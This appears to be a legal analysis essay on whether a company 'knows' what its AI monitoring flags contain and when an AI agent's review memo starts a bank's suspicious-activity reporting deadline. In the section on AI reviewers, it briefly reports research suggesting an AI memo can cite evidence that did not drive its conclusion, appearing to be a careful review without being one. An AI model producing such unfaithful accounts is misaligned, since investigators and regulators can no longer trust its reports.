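In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted a single corporate enforcement policy, which rewards companies that disclose wrongdoing and cooperate. The law firm Robins Kaplan says that the policy covers federal criminal cases except most antitrust matters, and that prosecutors now want "names, facts, and proof, not abstract corporate fault".

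On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors assessing compliance at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department calls "Super Intelligence". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that, under the guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. The guidance is mainly about crimes that AI might help to cause, so it does not settle what a company knows when its AI detects somebody else's crime. But prosecutors may give a company credit if detection leads it to self-report promptly, and they will ask how its managers learn of incidents and respond to them.

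These policies make a federal prosecution based only on knowledge added together unlikely for now. But they do not bind the courts, and a later administration could still rely on *Bank of New England*. That administration may take office before the time limit for prosecuting today's conduct runs out. State prosecutors, such as those in Massachusetts, may not follow the policies.

### Three versions of the flag

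The doctrine's effect on an AI flag depends on who knew what, as the following three versions of the case about the chief financial officer's supplier illustrate. They leave out the officer, who knows everything, because a court might not attribute that knowledge to the bank if the officer was stealing from it.

| Version | Who knows the address is vacant | Who knows whose account it is | Where the two facts meet |
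|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the flag | No employee | No employee | In the flag |
| An analyst read the flag without the context | The analyst, from the flag | A payroll clerk | Nowhere |
| The monitor joined the facts | A property manager | A payroll clerk | In the flag, unread |

No employee has opened the flag or seen the address and account holder's name that the monitor found in outside databases. The trial judge in *Bank of New England* defined the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their employment. On these facts, that total includes nothing about the supplier. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court to extend the doctrine from what employees know to what the bank's systems contain.

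The prosecutor could argue that the reason for the doctrine, that a company should not benefit from dividing information among its employees, applies equally to information left in a machine. But when regulators have wanted to include machines, they have said so expressly, as FinCEN did when it counted a bank's automated systems for the purpose of adding up cash. FinCEN would have had little need to mention systems if a bank's knowledge already included everything in its computers.

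The extension would also require deciding which parts of an unread flag count as the bank's knowledge. As with imputation under agency law, a court could more easily count the vacant address and the name on the account than the conclusion that the supplier is a sham.

This flag mentions only the supplier's vacant address. An analyst reads it, assumes that the supplier has moved and closes the flag. A payroll clerk has noticed that the supplier's account is the one into which the bank pays the chief financial officer's salary, but assumes that the officer is claiming back expenses.

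The doctrine already covers this version because each fact is in an employee's mind. It doesn't matter that the analyst learned about the address from an AI monitor rather than a letter. Both employees must have learned the facts within the scope of their jobs, so the clerk's knowledge would probably not count if it came from gossip at a party.

The bank would not necessarily be convicted, because under *Bank of New England* a prosecutor must prove wilfulness separately, and neither the analyst nor the clerk meant to hide anything. Under Tatel's approach, the court would ask why nobody had connected the two facts. If the analyst had no way to look up an account number, that might be an ordinary weakness in the bank's procedures. If managers had removed the analysts' access after earlier flags embarrassed an executive, the failure would look much more like recklessness.

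The bank's position is weaker if the law requires only that it had "reason to suspect", because combining the two facts then does not attribute to the bank a guilty mind that no one had. A court could still ask whether the bank had a reasonable opportunity to combine the evidence.

A property manager has seen an address on an invoice and knows it is a vacant plot because she drives past it to inspect a branch. The payroll clerk knows who holds the account. The monitor finds both facts in the bank's records, combines them, and writes a flag saying that the officer probably controls a sham supplier, but nobody opens the flag.

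Joining two facts can matter a great deal. Suppose that one supplier in 10,000 is a sham, and that each fact is 100 times as common among sham suppliers as among genuine ones. Either fact alone raises the chance that this supplier is a sham to only about 1%. If the two facts are independent within each group, both together raise it to about 50%:

odds of a sham = (1 / 9,999) × 100 × 100 ≈ 1

The manager and the clerk can therefore each have good reason to think nothing is wrong, while anyone who knew both facts would see about an even chance of fraud.

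Under the doctrine, the bank knows both facts, and would know them even if it had never installed a monitor. Whether it also knows or suspects the conclusion depends on what it means to add knowledge together. On a narrow view, adding knowledge only produces a list of facts, so the bank knows that the plot is vacant and that the account is the officer's, but does not know or suspect anything that follows from those facts until a person works it out.

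*United States v. Anzalone*, a 1985 First Circuit decision, gives the narrow view some support. As Bownes describes it, a customer bought nine cheques on nine separate days, none for more than $10,000 and totalling $75,000. The court held that the bank committed no crime by not reporting the purchases, because it did not know that the customer was splitting them up. The bank's staff had handled every purchase, but nobody had recognised the pattern. The support is limited because Bownes does not mention any argument in *Anzalone* about combining the employees' knowledge.

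The broader view comes from the trucking case, where the court refused to excuse a company just because no individual had all the information and understood what it meant. The court effectively imagined one employee who had all the information and asked what that person would have realised. Someone who knew about both the vacant plot and the account would quickly suspect the chief financial officer. On this view, the bank is responsible for that conclusion, but not because of the monitor, since the imagined employee would have reached it unaided.

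The broader view needs a limit, or a company would know everything that a clever person could deduce from what its employees know. A sensible limit would be what an ordinary employee with the same facts would have noticed. A connection between two facts about one supplier falls within that limit. But if the monitor finds a laundering network in the timing of 40,000 small payments, a pattern that no analyst would have noticed even with every record available, the inference exists only in the machine's output. A court would have to extend the doctrine to attribute it to the company, just as it would for a flag that nobody opened.

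The unread flag is still useful evidence when the facts are easy to connect. The bank would struggle to argue that nobody could have been expected to connect a property manager's observation with a payroll clerk's, since its own software did so. The flag also partly answers the complaint that the doctrine pieces together scraps of knowledge from employees who never spoke to each other, because a single document inside the bank already contained those scraps. It does not answer the more serious complaint that nobody at the bank had a guilty mind. For that, a prosecutor would need evidence of why nobody read the flag, and the reason might amount to wilful blindness.

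The third version also assumes that employees still know the separate facts. At the Prudential branch, a teller counted out the cash and could remember McDonough. In a heavily automated bank, the supplier's address may be in an electronic invoice and the officer's account number in a payroll database, and no employee may have looked at either. Adding together what employees know would then again yield nothing, whatever the monitoring system had detected. Some scholars have therefore proposed replacing the doctrine with rules based directly on the company's systems.

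## Rules and proposals that count systems as part of what the company knows

A company's files can contain everything needed to expose a sham supplier even if no employee remembers any of it. German courts have long held companies responsible for such information, and some Australian judges now infer what a company intended from the systems it runs. Several scholars would go further, but their proposals are not law.

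### Germany: what the company should have stored and looked up

German lawyers call the attribution of knowledge *Wissenszurechnung*. The leading ruling came in 1996, when the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided a dispute over a company's sale of contaminated land. The court said that a company must organise its internal communication properly. It must record information likely to matter legally later, and look it up when there is a reason to. If a company neglects either duty, a court can treat it as knowing what it would have learned from the record.

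A company's duty to store information depends on how important the information seemed at the time, and its duty to search for it depends on the reason for searching and how difficult the search would be. The judges wanted a buyer to be no worse off dealing with a company than with an individual, who would remember the information. But individuals also forget, and the court refused to treat companies as knowing far more than any person could.

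In the case of the chief financial officer's supplier, the German rule would not require anyone at the bank to remember the vacant address or the account number. If one is on an electronic invoice and the other is in the payroll database, a German court would ask whether anyone had a reason to compare them. Approving a new supplier is arguably a reason, and so is a flag. The German rule therefore covers stored information that the American collective knowledge doctrine does not, since the judge in *Bank of New England* added together only what employees knew.

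A monitor also makes searching easy, so the bank can hardly say that comparing two databases was too much trouble. It is less clear that the bank knows every conclusion its software reaches. If the monitor finds a laundering network in the timing of 40,000 payments, nobody had recorded that conclusion, so the bank did not fail to look it up. The 1996 comparison with human memory is a reason not to extend the rule that far. German scholars were discussing such problems by 2018, when Gerald Spindler and Andreas Seidel wrote about big data and the attribution of knowledge, and Philipp Hacker wrote about AI.

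The rule applies mainly to contracts and similar civil disputes. In 2016, in a claim for deliberately and immorally causing harm, the same court refused to combine several employees' knowledge into a guilty state of mind. It required one responsible representative to have that complete state of mind. Germany's anti-laundering law avoids much of this difficulty because section 43 of the Money Laundering Act requires a report when facts indicate that property comes from a crime, and a flag can contain such facts.

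### Australia: intentions built into a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has developed the theory of systems intentionality, which holds that companies manifest their states of mind through their systems of conduct, policies and practices (Bant 2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). On this theory, a system is evidence of the company's intention and also embodies it, so a court need not look for a person who had that intention.

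The theory reached the High Court of Australia in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a case about a college that sold online courses. The government lent each student the fee, paying it to the college if the student was still enrolled on a cut-off date. The student then owed the government 120% of the fee. Agents on a 20% commission brought in more than 90% of enrolments, and the college knew that some were signing up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course.

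The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned new recruits to check that they understood the cost, and it withdrew students it could not contact before the cut-off date. The withdrawals alone had removed about half of the students. In September 2015, with its market share falling, the college stopped the withdrawals and replaced its staff's calls with calls that the agent started and sat in on.

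The competition regulator, the ACCC, accused the college of unconscionable conduct. The college replied that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. It lost, but the judges answered this argument in different ways:

- Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot did not need a theory of corporate minds. The statute lets a court consider what was reasonably foreseeable, so the regulator did not have to prove that the college intended the misconduct.
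- Justice Gordon drew on Bant's work and wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems." She inferred the college's intention from its removal of the safeguards. Her list of possible evidence about a system includes "default settings on automated programs".
- Justice Edelman described a way to attribute "the actions of automated processes" to a company without finding a person whose act or intention counts as the company's. The senior people who control the company must have authorised the system.

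Two of the seven judges therefore clearly endorsed the approach. Bant thinks two others arguably supported Gordon's analysis, but concedes that the endorsement was "necessarily partial and constrained". Two accounts of the ruling go further than the judgments do. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published a week after the ruling, says the whole court found that companies think and act through their systems, and extends the result to wrongdoing through AI. LSJ's summary also attributes the systems approach to the whole court.

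Bant's university, the University of Western Australia, lists court decisions that cite her work. Its entry *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Holista Colltech Ltd* (2024) records a citation five months before *Productivity Partners*, in a case about a reporting duty, namely a company's duty to keep the stock market informed. The entry does not describe the judge as adopting the theory. Another entry, *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), describes a Victorian judge as approving the theory in April 2026 as a way to prove the mental states required for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving the abuse of public power. If that entry is accurate, the theory has spread beyond consumer law.

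Systems intentionality works best for showing what a company was trying to do. If a bank set its monitor to skip payments approved by executives, a court could treat the setting as evidence that the bank meant to leave executives unexamined, even if nobody remembered choosing it. But the theory is much less useful for showing whether the bank suspected a particular executive. Gordon's example of knowledge built into a system is a predatory business model that makes money only if vulnerable customers exist. A company that runs one must know that there are such customers, but it may not know who they are. Similarly, a bank that installs a laundering monitor must know that some customers launder money, but it may not know which ones.

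Edelman's reasoning could support a bolder argument if the monitor acts on its own flags. He defines intention as a reason for behaving in a certain way, and would apply the concept to a system as if it were a natural person. Somebody who stops a payment because it looks like laundering suspects laundering, so a bank whose monitor stops a payment for that reason arguably suspects it too. The argument is weaker if the monitor only queues its flags for an analyst, because such a system is designed to find out whether a suspicion is justified. On Bant's theory, that design is evidence that the bank has not yet reached a conclusion.

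The case also shows that a court will not necessarily assume that a manager left emailed flags unread. Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, argued that the evidence showed he had received certain emails but not that he had read them. Edelman said the trial judge was right to reject this argument. Wills had not given evidence himself.

### Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness

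*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) argues that American courts confuse information with knowledge. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to say whether you have $5, but you don't know until you add it up and get $4.94. If prosecutors must find one employee who knew everything, a company can avoid knowledge by keeping its information scattered. If courts add together what all employees know and include every conclusion that follows, they may treat the company as knowing far too much.

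Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes that judges treat a company as knowing whatever any employee knows within the job, plus any inference from employees' knowledge that is not too "distant". The distance depends on two factors:

- Effort is what it would cost this company to design, install and run an information system that would put an employee in a position to know the inference.
- Obviousness is the proportion of similar companies whose systems would do so. Similarity could depend on size, industry and complexity.

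A court would be more likely to find knowledge if the inference needed few resources and most similar companies would have made it. Diamantis gives no formula for combining the two factors, so judges would have to decide how to treat an inference that needs few resources but that similar companies rarely make.

The test works well when a property manager knows the supplier's address is vacant, a payroll clerk knows whose account the supplier uses, and the monitor has connected the two facts in an unread flag. The bank already has the system, so it would need to do little more than open the flag. If most similar banks compare suppliers' accounts with those of their staff, the inference is also obvious. Diamantis would probably treat the bank as knowing that the chief financial officer is connected to a supplier with no real premises.

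Under Diamantis's test, a company would also count as knowing more as technology improved. A laundering network hidden in 40,000 payments may be too distant an inference today, but would become less distant as monitors became cheaper and more banks bought them. The test does not help if both starting facts are only in databases, because Diamantis looks for corporate knowledge in what employees know, and no employee would know either fact.

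### Databases as part of the company's mind

Diamantis addressed machines more directly in a 2020 article on the "extended corporate mind". The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down what he learns and consults his notebook as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, says legal scholars make a similar argument that a company's servers, databases and algorithms are parts of the corporate mind. The company would then know what those systems contain.

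The comparison suits a customer database better than an AI flag. Otto accepts what is written in his notebook without checking it, and Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook worked like a memory partly because of this trust. A bank that reviews every flag because 92% of them are wrong does not trust its monitor in this way. The theory therefore gives the bank a reason to accept that it knows the supplier's recorded address, but little reason to accept that it believes the supplier is a sham. The argument would be stronger if the bank let an AI agent act on its own conclusions without review.

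### Using an AI's predictions as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people responsible for it, which avoids having to decide whether the system is part of anyone's mind. Courts would use the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. They would then map how developers, deployers and users contributed to the outcome, and divide responsibility among them.

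Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, the AI would not become a legal person. They compare the approach with Roman law, under which a master could be liable for a slave's business dealings even though the slave had no legal personality.

Suppose the monitor estimated a 40% chance that the chief financial officer's supplier was a sham. On this approach, the estimate would help to show constructive knowledge, because it would be evidence that the bank's managers could have foreseen the problem. But a reasonable manager might have found the problem impossible to predict without the software, so a court would still have to ask whether the managers should have had the output and read it.

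The proposal is also designed mainly for harm that AI helps to cause, such as a car crash or price-fixing. In those cases the AI acts on its own predictions, whereas a monitor predicts someone else's conduct. Even if courts extended the proposal to monitors, evidence of what managers could have foreseen would be useful mainly under a law whose test is whether they had reason to suspect something.

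### Perrier's formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier turns the idea of the extended mind into a formula, in which what a company knows depends on how quickly its systems can establish a fact and how reliable they are. The formula accounts for errors at three stages. A system can retrieve the wrong records or miss the right ones, a language model can misstate what the records contain, and the final check can reach the wrong answer.

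total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

score = (1 + cost / reference time)^−1 × (1 − total error)

The longer a method takes, the lower its score, and a method that takes exactly the reference time loses half its score. The company knows the fact if the score of its best available method reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose an AI agent takes 6 minutes to establish whether the chief financial officer controls the supplier, and the reference time is 60 minutes. Its error rates are 5% for retrieval, 2% for generation and 5% for verification.

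total error = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.116

score = (1 + 6/60)^−1 × 0.884 ≈ 0.80

With a threshold of 0.75, the bank knows. With a threshold of 0.85, it does not.

Perrier says a company has actual knowledge only if it has run the method and tested its reliability. Constructive knowledge requires only that a good enough method was available. In one of the paper's examples, a mid-sized bank keeps an old rules-based monitor to save money while its competitors adopt much better ones. A regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of a laundering scheme it missed.

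The result is quite sensitive to some of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Score |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 |
| Reference time of 10 minutes | 0.55 |
| Reference time of 600 minutes | 0.88 |
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 0.86 |
| Errors never overlap | 0.80 |

The original example assumes that errors at the three stages are independent. Perrier says that a company should measure the combined error directly if they are not. With errors this small, the assumption makes only a modest difference. The reference time matters much more. A court would still have to choose both the reference time and the threshold, because statistics cannot determine either. Perrier says the threshold should reflect the stakes or the legal standard.

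The formula also treats a final check only as another chance to make a mistake, even though the purpose of checking an AI's work is to catch errors from earlier stages. If the bank removed the check and the other error rates stayed the same, its score would rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

A more serious problem is choosing which error rate to use. The invented bank's monitor misses 40 reportable payments and wrongly flags 1,840 others, so it is wrong about only 1,880 payments in 1,000,000. With the same 6-minute figure, that error rate gives a score of 0.91, and the bank would seem to know that all 2,000 flagged payments were reportable. But 92% of the flags are wrong, and using that error rate instead gives a score of 0.07. Perrier recommends checking that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which would help expose the problem, but a court would need to require the error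 rate among flags.

In the paper's medical-device example, Perrier confuses the reliability of a method with the answer it gives. A system continuously tests the claim that fewer than 0.05% of a manufacturer's devices fail. One day it reports a failure rate of 0.1%. Perrier says that the safety claim now has a low score and is therefore false, so the manufacturer has actual knowledge of a potential defect. But the system is as fast and reliable as it was the day before, so its score should not have changed. A low score would mean that the manufacturer could not tell whether the device was safe. To reach Perrier's conclusion, a court should apply the high score to the opposite claim, that the failure rate exceeds 0.05%.

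Perrier tested the formula in a toy simulation using 62 invented company documents. The formula helps show what evidence a court should request, such as the cost of a search and the system's measured error rates, but it is not yet a safe way to decide whether a company knew something.

### Whether these rules would punish companies for monitoring

If a monitor's output counts as the company's knowledge, a company that installs one may become easier to prosecute than one that does no monitoring. Diamantis sees this problem in existing law, where audits help a company prevent crime but can also produce the knowledge that makes otherwise lawful conduct criminal. An AI monitor could make the problem worse because it produces so many findings.

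Suppose a manufacturer's monitor costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million in losses. The manufacturer should buy it. But if the law treats every flag as knowledge, and the flags that the manufacturer's staff misjudge add $2.5 million a year in expected penalties, the manufacturer is $500,000 better off without the monitor. The incentive to go without one disappears if a manufacturer with no monitor faces the same penalties because it should have had one.

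The main reply to the objection is that a company should not avoid being treated as knowing something by failing to store information, or by refusing to buy a system that its competitors use. The German rule, Diamantis and Perrier all support some version of this. The reply is weaker when few companies monitor, because the inference then isn't obvious under Diamantis's test, and a company with poor systems can also say that improving them would take a lot of effort. The first company in an industry to install a good monitor could make neither argument.

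Perrier's formula could discourage testing as well as monitoring. To be cautious, Perrier would replace each measured error rate with an upper limit that allows for the size of the test. One version of the limit, at 95% confidence, is:

upper limit = measured error + √(ln 20 / (2 × number of test cases))

If the bank tested each stage on 300 cases, this would add about 7 percentage points to each error rate and cut the score from 0.80 to 0.64. With 30,000 cases, the score would be 0.79. At a threshold of 0.70, the bank would count as knowing about the supplier if it had tested each stage on 30,000 cases, but not if it had tested on only 300. Perrier answers that using a poorly tested system for important decisions can be reckless or negligent. That would help a prosecutor only if the offence covers recklessness or negligence.

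The objection is weaker in banking, where the law requires companies to monitor, so a bank that switched off its monitor to avoid knowing about laundering would break that law. It is stronger where monitoring is voluntary. American online providers, for example, do not have to search for child sexual abuse material, so a provider worried that its flags would count as knowledge could lawfully stop searching.

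Governments can also reduce penalties for companies that monitor and report what they find, as the US Department of Justice's enforcement policy does. The reduction has to be large enough to outweigh the extra risk of getting caught. Diamantis quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's 2012 argument that the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations did not offer a large enough reduction.

Making companies responsible for everything in their systems creates the opposite danger. Diamantis quotes a federal court's warning that imputing every bit of every employee's knowledge "would likely paralyze a corporation". If the law treated a bank as knowing that every flag was right, the bank would have good reason to report them all.

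Attributing to the company only the facts in a flag, and not its conclusion, would reduce both dangers. So would giving the company time to check, as the American product-safety rules do when information is ambiguous. A flag would then require the company to investigate promptly, which would deter monitoring much less than treating the company as immediately knowing of a crime.

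## When a flag starts the reporting clock

American banking regulators already give banks time to check a flag. A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, and under the regulators' guidance that period starts when the bank decides that the activity is suspicious, not when its monitoring system flags it. The guidance was written when software raised alerts and people reviewed them. AI agents now do some of the reviewing, which makes the starting date harder to identify.

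### From the flag to a decision

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the 30-day filing period runs from "initial detection by the bank of facts that may constitute a basis" for a report. If the bank has not identified a suspect by then, it has up to 30 more days to identify one. FinCEN and four other agencies repeated both limits in their October 2025 answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs).

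The regulators have for many years rejected the view that a flag starts the reporting clock. The regulation could easily be read that way, because the monitor belongs to the bank, it has detected something, and facts that "may" justify a report need not be strong.

Under guidance from October 2000, which the FFIEC manual still follows, the clock starts when an organisation "knows or has reason to suspect" that the activity meets a definition of suspicious activity. BankersOnline's *When Does the 30-Day Time Period* includes FinCEN's May 2006 clarification that initial detection does not mean "the moment a transaction is highlighted for review", because an innocent event, such as an inheritance, can make a payment stand out. The clock starts only after the organisation conducts "an appropriate review" and determines that the transaction is suspicious.

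The two versions set slightly different tests. A bank can have reason to suspect a customer before anyone there has reached a conclusion, so the 2000 wording could start the clock earlier than the 2006 wording. The FFIEC manual includes both in consecutive paragraphs without reconciling them. A bank will naturally rely on the 2006 wording, but an examiner who finds damning evidence in a half-finished review could point to the 2000 wording.

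Banks kept asking what "initial detection" meant, so in October 2008 FinCEN published three examples, which appear in FinCEN's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*:

- A customer deposits $9,900 on each of two business days. A teller tells an analyst, who concludes that the customer is probably structuring and passes the case to an investigator. The clock starts with the analyst's conclusion.
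- An import and export business suddenly begins sending and receiving large wire transfers involving high-risk countries. The monitor alerts the officer in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance, who cannot tell whether the transfers are suspicious. An investigator researches the business for ten days and finds no apparent lawful purpose. The clock starts with the investigator's conclusion.
- A customer buys money orders from several of a firm's agents in one day. Software alerts an assistant, who refers the case to an officer. The officer finds more transactions a few days later but still cannot decide. A week after that, the customer wires money to a high-risk country and tells an agent's employee something alarming. The clock starts when the officer hears about this and decides that the activity is suspicious.

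Rank makes no difference in these examples, because FinCEN starts the clock when someone first reviews the activity and decides that it is suspicious. In the first example, a junior analyst's conclusion starts the clock before an investigator has looked at the case. In the second, a senior officer reads the alert, but the clock does not start.

Suppose the monitor flags the chief financial officer's payments on 1 March 2026, and an investigator decides on 25 March that they are suspicious.

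| Starting date | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, 1 March | 31 March | 30 April |
| Determination, 25 March | 24 April | 24 May |

The officer is an identified suspect, so the bank has 30 days from the determination and must file by 24 April. If the clock had started with the flag, the bank would have had only six days left when the investigator decided.

If the laundering is still going on and needs immediate attention, the bank must telephone law enforcement at once rather than simply use the full 30 days, and must then file the report.

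The monitor will probably flag the same supplier again. In 2000 FinCEN suggested reporting continuing activity at least every 90 days, and many people came to treat this as a duty to keep reviewing the customer. The 2025 FAQs say that a bank doesn't need to do a separate review after a report if its ordinary controls are reasonably designed to catch further suspicious activity. If a bank still follows the 90-day timetable and files its first report on 24 April, the next period would end on 23 July and the bank would file again by 22 August.

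### How long the review can take

If the clock starts only after a review, a bank could postpone its deadline indefinitely by never finishing the review. FinCEN's 2006 guidance therefore requires the bank to begin reviewing promptly after it identifies unusual activity that warrants investigation, and to finish within a "reasonable period of time".

FinCEN did not set a number of days. A reasonable time depends on the facts and on how well the bank's process works, and the key factor is whether the bank has adequate written procedures and follows them. If the invented bank's procedures allow ten days to review a flag about an executive, it will have trouble justifying a 24-day review. A harder case can also justify a longer review. FinCEN's investigator needed ten days to understand an international trading business, but someone could check a supplier's address and bank account in an afternoon.

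The bank should also be able to prove when it made its decision. Without a record of the investigator's decision on 25 March, it would find it hard to show that its 30 days began then. The FFIEC manual tells banks to document their reasons for filing or not filing, but its opening note now refers examiners to the 2025 FAQs, under which a bank need not document a decision not to file. Banks still need written review procedures, because the agencies said they were not altering any existing requirement.

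Reviewers can sometimes get an innocent explanation for a flagged transaction by asking the customer. Federal law prohibits a bank from revealing that it has filed a suspicious activity report, which can make staff nervous about speaking to the customer. In September 2026, five agencies confirmed that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Asking the person involved is a poor first step when the subject is an insider, such as the bank's own chief financial officer.

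None of the main rule changes proposed in 2026 would change when the reporting clock starts. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed rewriting the rules on anti-laundering programmes, which are the policies, testing, staff and training that each bank must have. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October. On 17 November, the FDIC (2026) welcomed another FinCEN proposal, on how banks check their customers.

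The April proposal could still affect how regulators respond to slow reviews. Under it, a bank with a properly designed programme would face major action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. One slow review would be unlikely to qualify, but a pattern of them might.

### Laws that start the clock elsewhere

The clock for a currency transaction report starts with the transaction. Under eCFR's *Filing of reports*, a bank must file within 15 days after the day of the transaction. If a customer deposits $12,000 in cash on 1 March, the report is due by 16 March, even if a monitor doesn't flag the deposit until 20 March.

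The GDPR is closer to the American rule on suspicious activity, because under both, an alert alone usually doesn't start the clock. A company has 72 hours to report a data breach, starting when it is reasonably certain that the breach occurred. If a monitor raises an intrusion alert on Monday morning and staff confirm the breach on Tuesday afternoon, the company normally has until Friday afternoon.

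The European company must be more certain than the American bank before its clock starts, but it then has a tenth of the time to report. After a first check, each of the invented bank's flags has an 18% chance of being right. That might be enough for suspicion, but it is far below reasonable certainty.

HIPAA, the health privacy law, is stricter about slow reviews because it uses a reasonable-diligence test. If a diligent hospital would have understood a flag by 4 March, the clock starts then, even if nobody reads the flag until 25 March. The banking guidance has no equivalent rule. On its 2006 wording, the 30 days run from the bank's actual determination, although an examiner can criticise the bank for taking too long to reach it.

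### When an AI agent has done the review

In FinCEN's examples, software raises the alert and a person thinks about it. Suppose instead that after the flag on 1 March, an AI agent examines the payments to the chief financial officer's supplier. It finds that the supplier's address is vacant and matches the supplier's bank account to the officer's. It considers whether the supplier has moved or the officer is claiming back expenses, rejects both explanations, and on 2 March writes a two-page memo concluding that the payments are suspicious. An investigator reads the memo on 25 March and agrees.

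The report is due on 1 April if the memo is the determination, or on 24 April if the investigator's agreement is. A bank that files on 20 April is 19 days late in the first case and four days early in the second.

FinCEN's reasoning somewhat supports the earlier date. It excluded flags because an innocent event can make a payment look unusual, but the agent has already looked for such an event. The 2006 guidance also requires a review without specifying that a person must do it. The 2025 FAQs refer to a review as "manual or otherwise", though only when explaining that banks need not conduct a separate one after filing.

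In the example of the $9,900 deposits, the analyst's conclusion started the clock even though an investigator was going to look at the case next, so a later human check does not by itself postpone the start date.

The OCC's 2019 letter on automated structuring reports describes a bank's plan to file them generally within 30 days of the alert. The alert was the obvious starting point because there was no human determination to count from. The OCC did not rule on when the clock starts.

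The guidance also contains good arguments for the later date. FinCEN said that "system-generated reports" are not initial detection, and the agent's memo is a report generated by a system. FinCEN was probably thinking of lists of unusual transactions, but it did not make an exception for well-argued reports.

The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and expects an individual or committee to make it after trained and experienced staff have researched the case. This is limited evidence of when the clock starts, because the $9,900 example shows that it can start before the person with final authority has decided anything.

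A stronger argument for the later date is that the review has to be "appropriate". The faithfulness test by Torres and colleagues suggests that a memo can cite real evidence that did not determine its conclusion, and so look like a careful review without being one. The OCC's reasoning also supports the later date, because deciding whether an executive secretly controls a supplier is much harder than spotting a run of cash deposits.

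Whether the agent's flag starts the clock probably depends on what the bank has authorized the agent to do. If the agent can file a report without anybody's approval, its conclusion is the only determination, so the clock has to start then. If an investigator must decide, the agent is more like an analyst who refers a case without making a formal determination, and under FinCEN's guidance such a referral does not start the clock.

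A bank could abuse that distinction by telling its agent to collect evidence but never to write the word "suspicious". The 2000 wording is the best protection against this, because a bank that holds a memo about the vacant address and the officer's account may have reason to suspect, however the memo labels its conclusion.

How often investigators agree with the agent also matters. If they accept 95 of every 100 memos that conclude a payment is suspicious, their approval starts to look like a formality, and the memo's date becomes a more convincing start for the reporting clock than the approval date. If they reject 60 of every 100, the memo is closer to a well-documented flag.

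The choice of date makes little difference if a bank reads its memos quickly. If the investigator had agreed on 4 March, the report would have been due on 3 April instead of 1 April. The 23-day gap arose because the memo went unread, and even if only a person can make the determination, 23 days is a long time to review a two-page memo. As more banks adopt time-saving agents like the ones Crosman described at FNBO, examiners may expect faster reviews.

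### What regulators have said about AI reviewers

In 2025 and 2026, regulators encouraged banks to use AI but did not say whether an AI system's conclusions start the reporting clock. In the 2025 FAQs, the agencies said that their answer on structuring should not conflict with the OCC's letter or with a bank's ability to use "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems". This preserves the OCC's permission for simple cases but does not extend it to an AI agent that investigates complicated ones.

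FinCEN's April 2026 proposal names machine learning and generative AI among the approaches that banks should consider. It adds that a bank experimenting responsibly will not face a greater risk of enforcement "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". The word "solely" limits that promise, so a bank could still face enforcement for what its AI agent missed or for filing a report late.

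Under the proposal, FinCEN could also count a bank's use of AI in the bank's favour when considering enforcement, according to a summary on Mondaq. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes wording about "demonstrable outputs" showing that the bank's programme is effective, so buying an agent would not be enough. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, lists the effective deployment of AI among the reforms that the proposal does not cover.

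An agent that closes flags raises a more serious problem than one that recommends reports. If it wrongly decides that the chief financial officer's payments are innocent, nobody determines that they are suspicious, and under the 2006 wording the 30 days never begin. The OCC's letter gives little support for letting an agent close flags. It was about automatic filing, where the likely mistake is an unnecessary report, and even there the OCC warned that automation could leave suspicious activity unreported. A bank that lets an agent close flags without a human check would have to show that the agent's work was an appropriate review, and neither FinCEN nor the OCC has said what would prove that.

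## Flags nobody reviewed, and flags reviewed and dropped

If nobody at the bank opens the flag on the chief financial officer's payments, the reporting deadline may never start to run. A court or regulator may still hold the bank responsible for what it should have known, for deliberately not looking, or for running a monitoring programme that did not work.

### What the company should have known

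American lawyers use two similar phrases for constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to someone who should have known a fact. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, a person has "reason to know" a fact if they have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. A person "should know" a fact if a reasonable person would have discovered it while carrying out a duty to someone else.

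An analyst who opens the flag, sees the vacant address and the officer's account number, and closes it without thinking about them has "reason to know" that something is wrong. For an unopened flag, "should know" fits better, because somebody would have had to open it first. The bank's opponent then has to show that a reasonable bank would have opened this flag in time, and that its contents would have revealed the problem. The second point is easy to show if the flag gives the address and the account number. It is much harder if the flag gives only a score of 0.83, because the reader would have had to investigate to find the problem.

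A prosecutor cannot rely on constructive knowledge if the law requires actual knowledge. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a former Intel employee sued over how his retirement money was invested. Intel argued that he had missed the deadline, which was three years after he gained "actual knowledge" of the facts, because it had given him documents containing those facts. He did not remember reading the documents. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that people do not necessarily have actual knowledge of the contents of a document they received but did not read.

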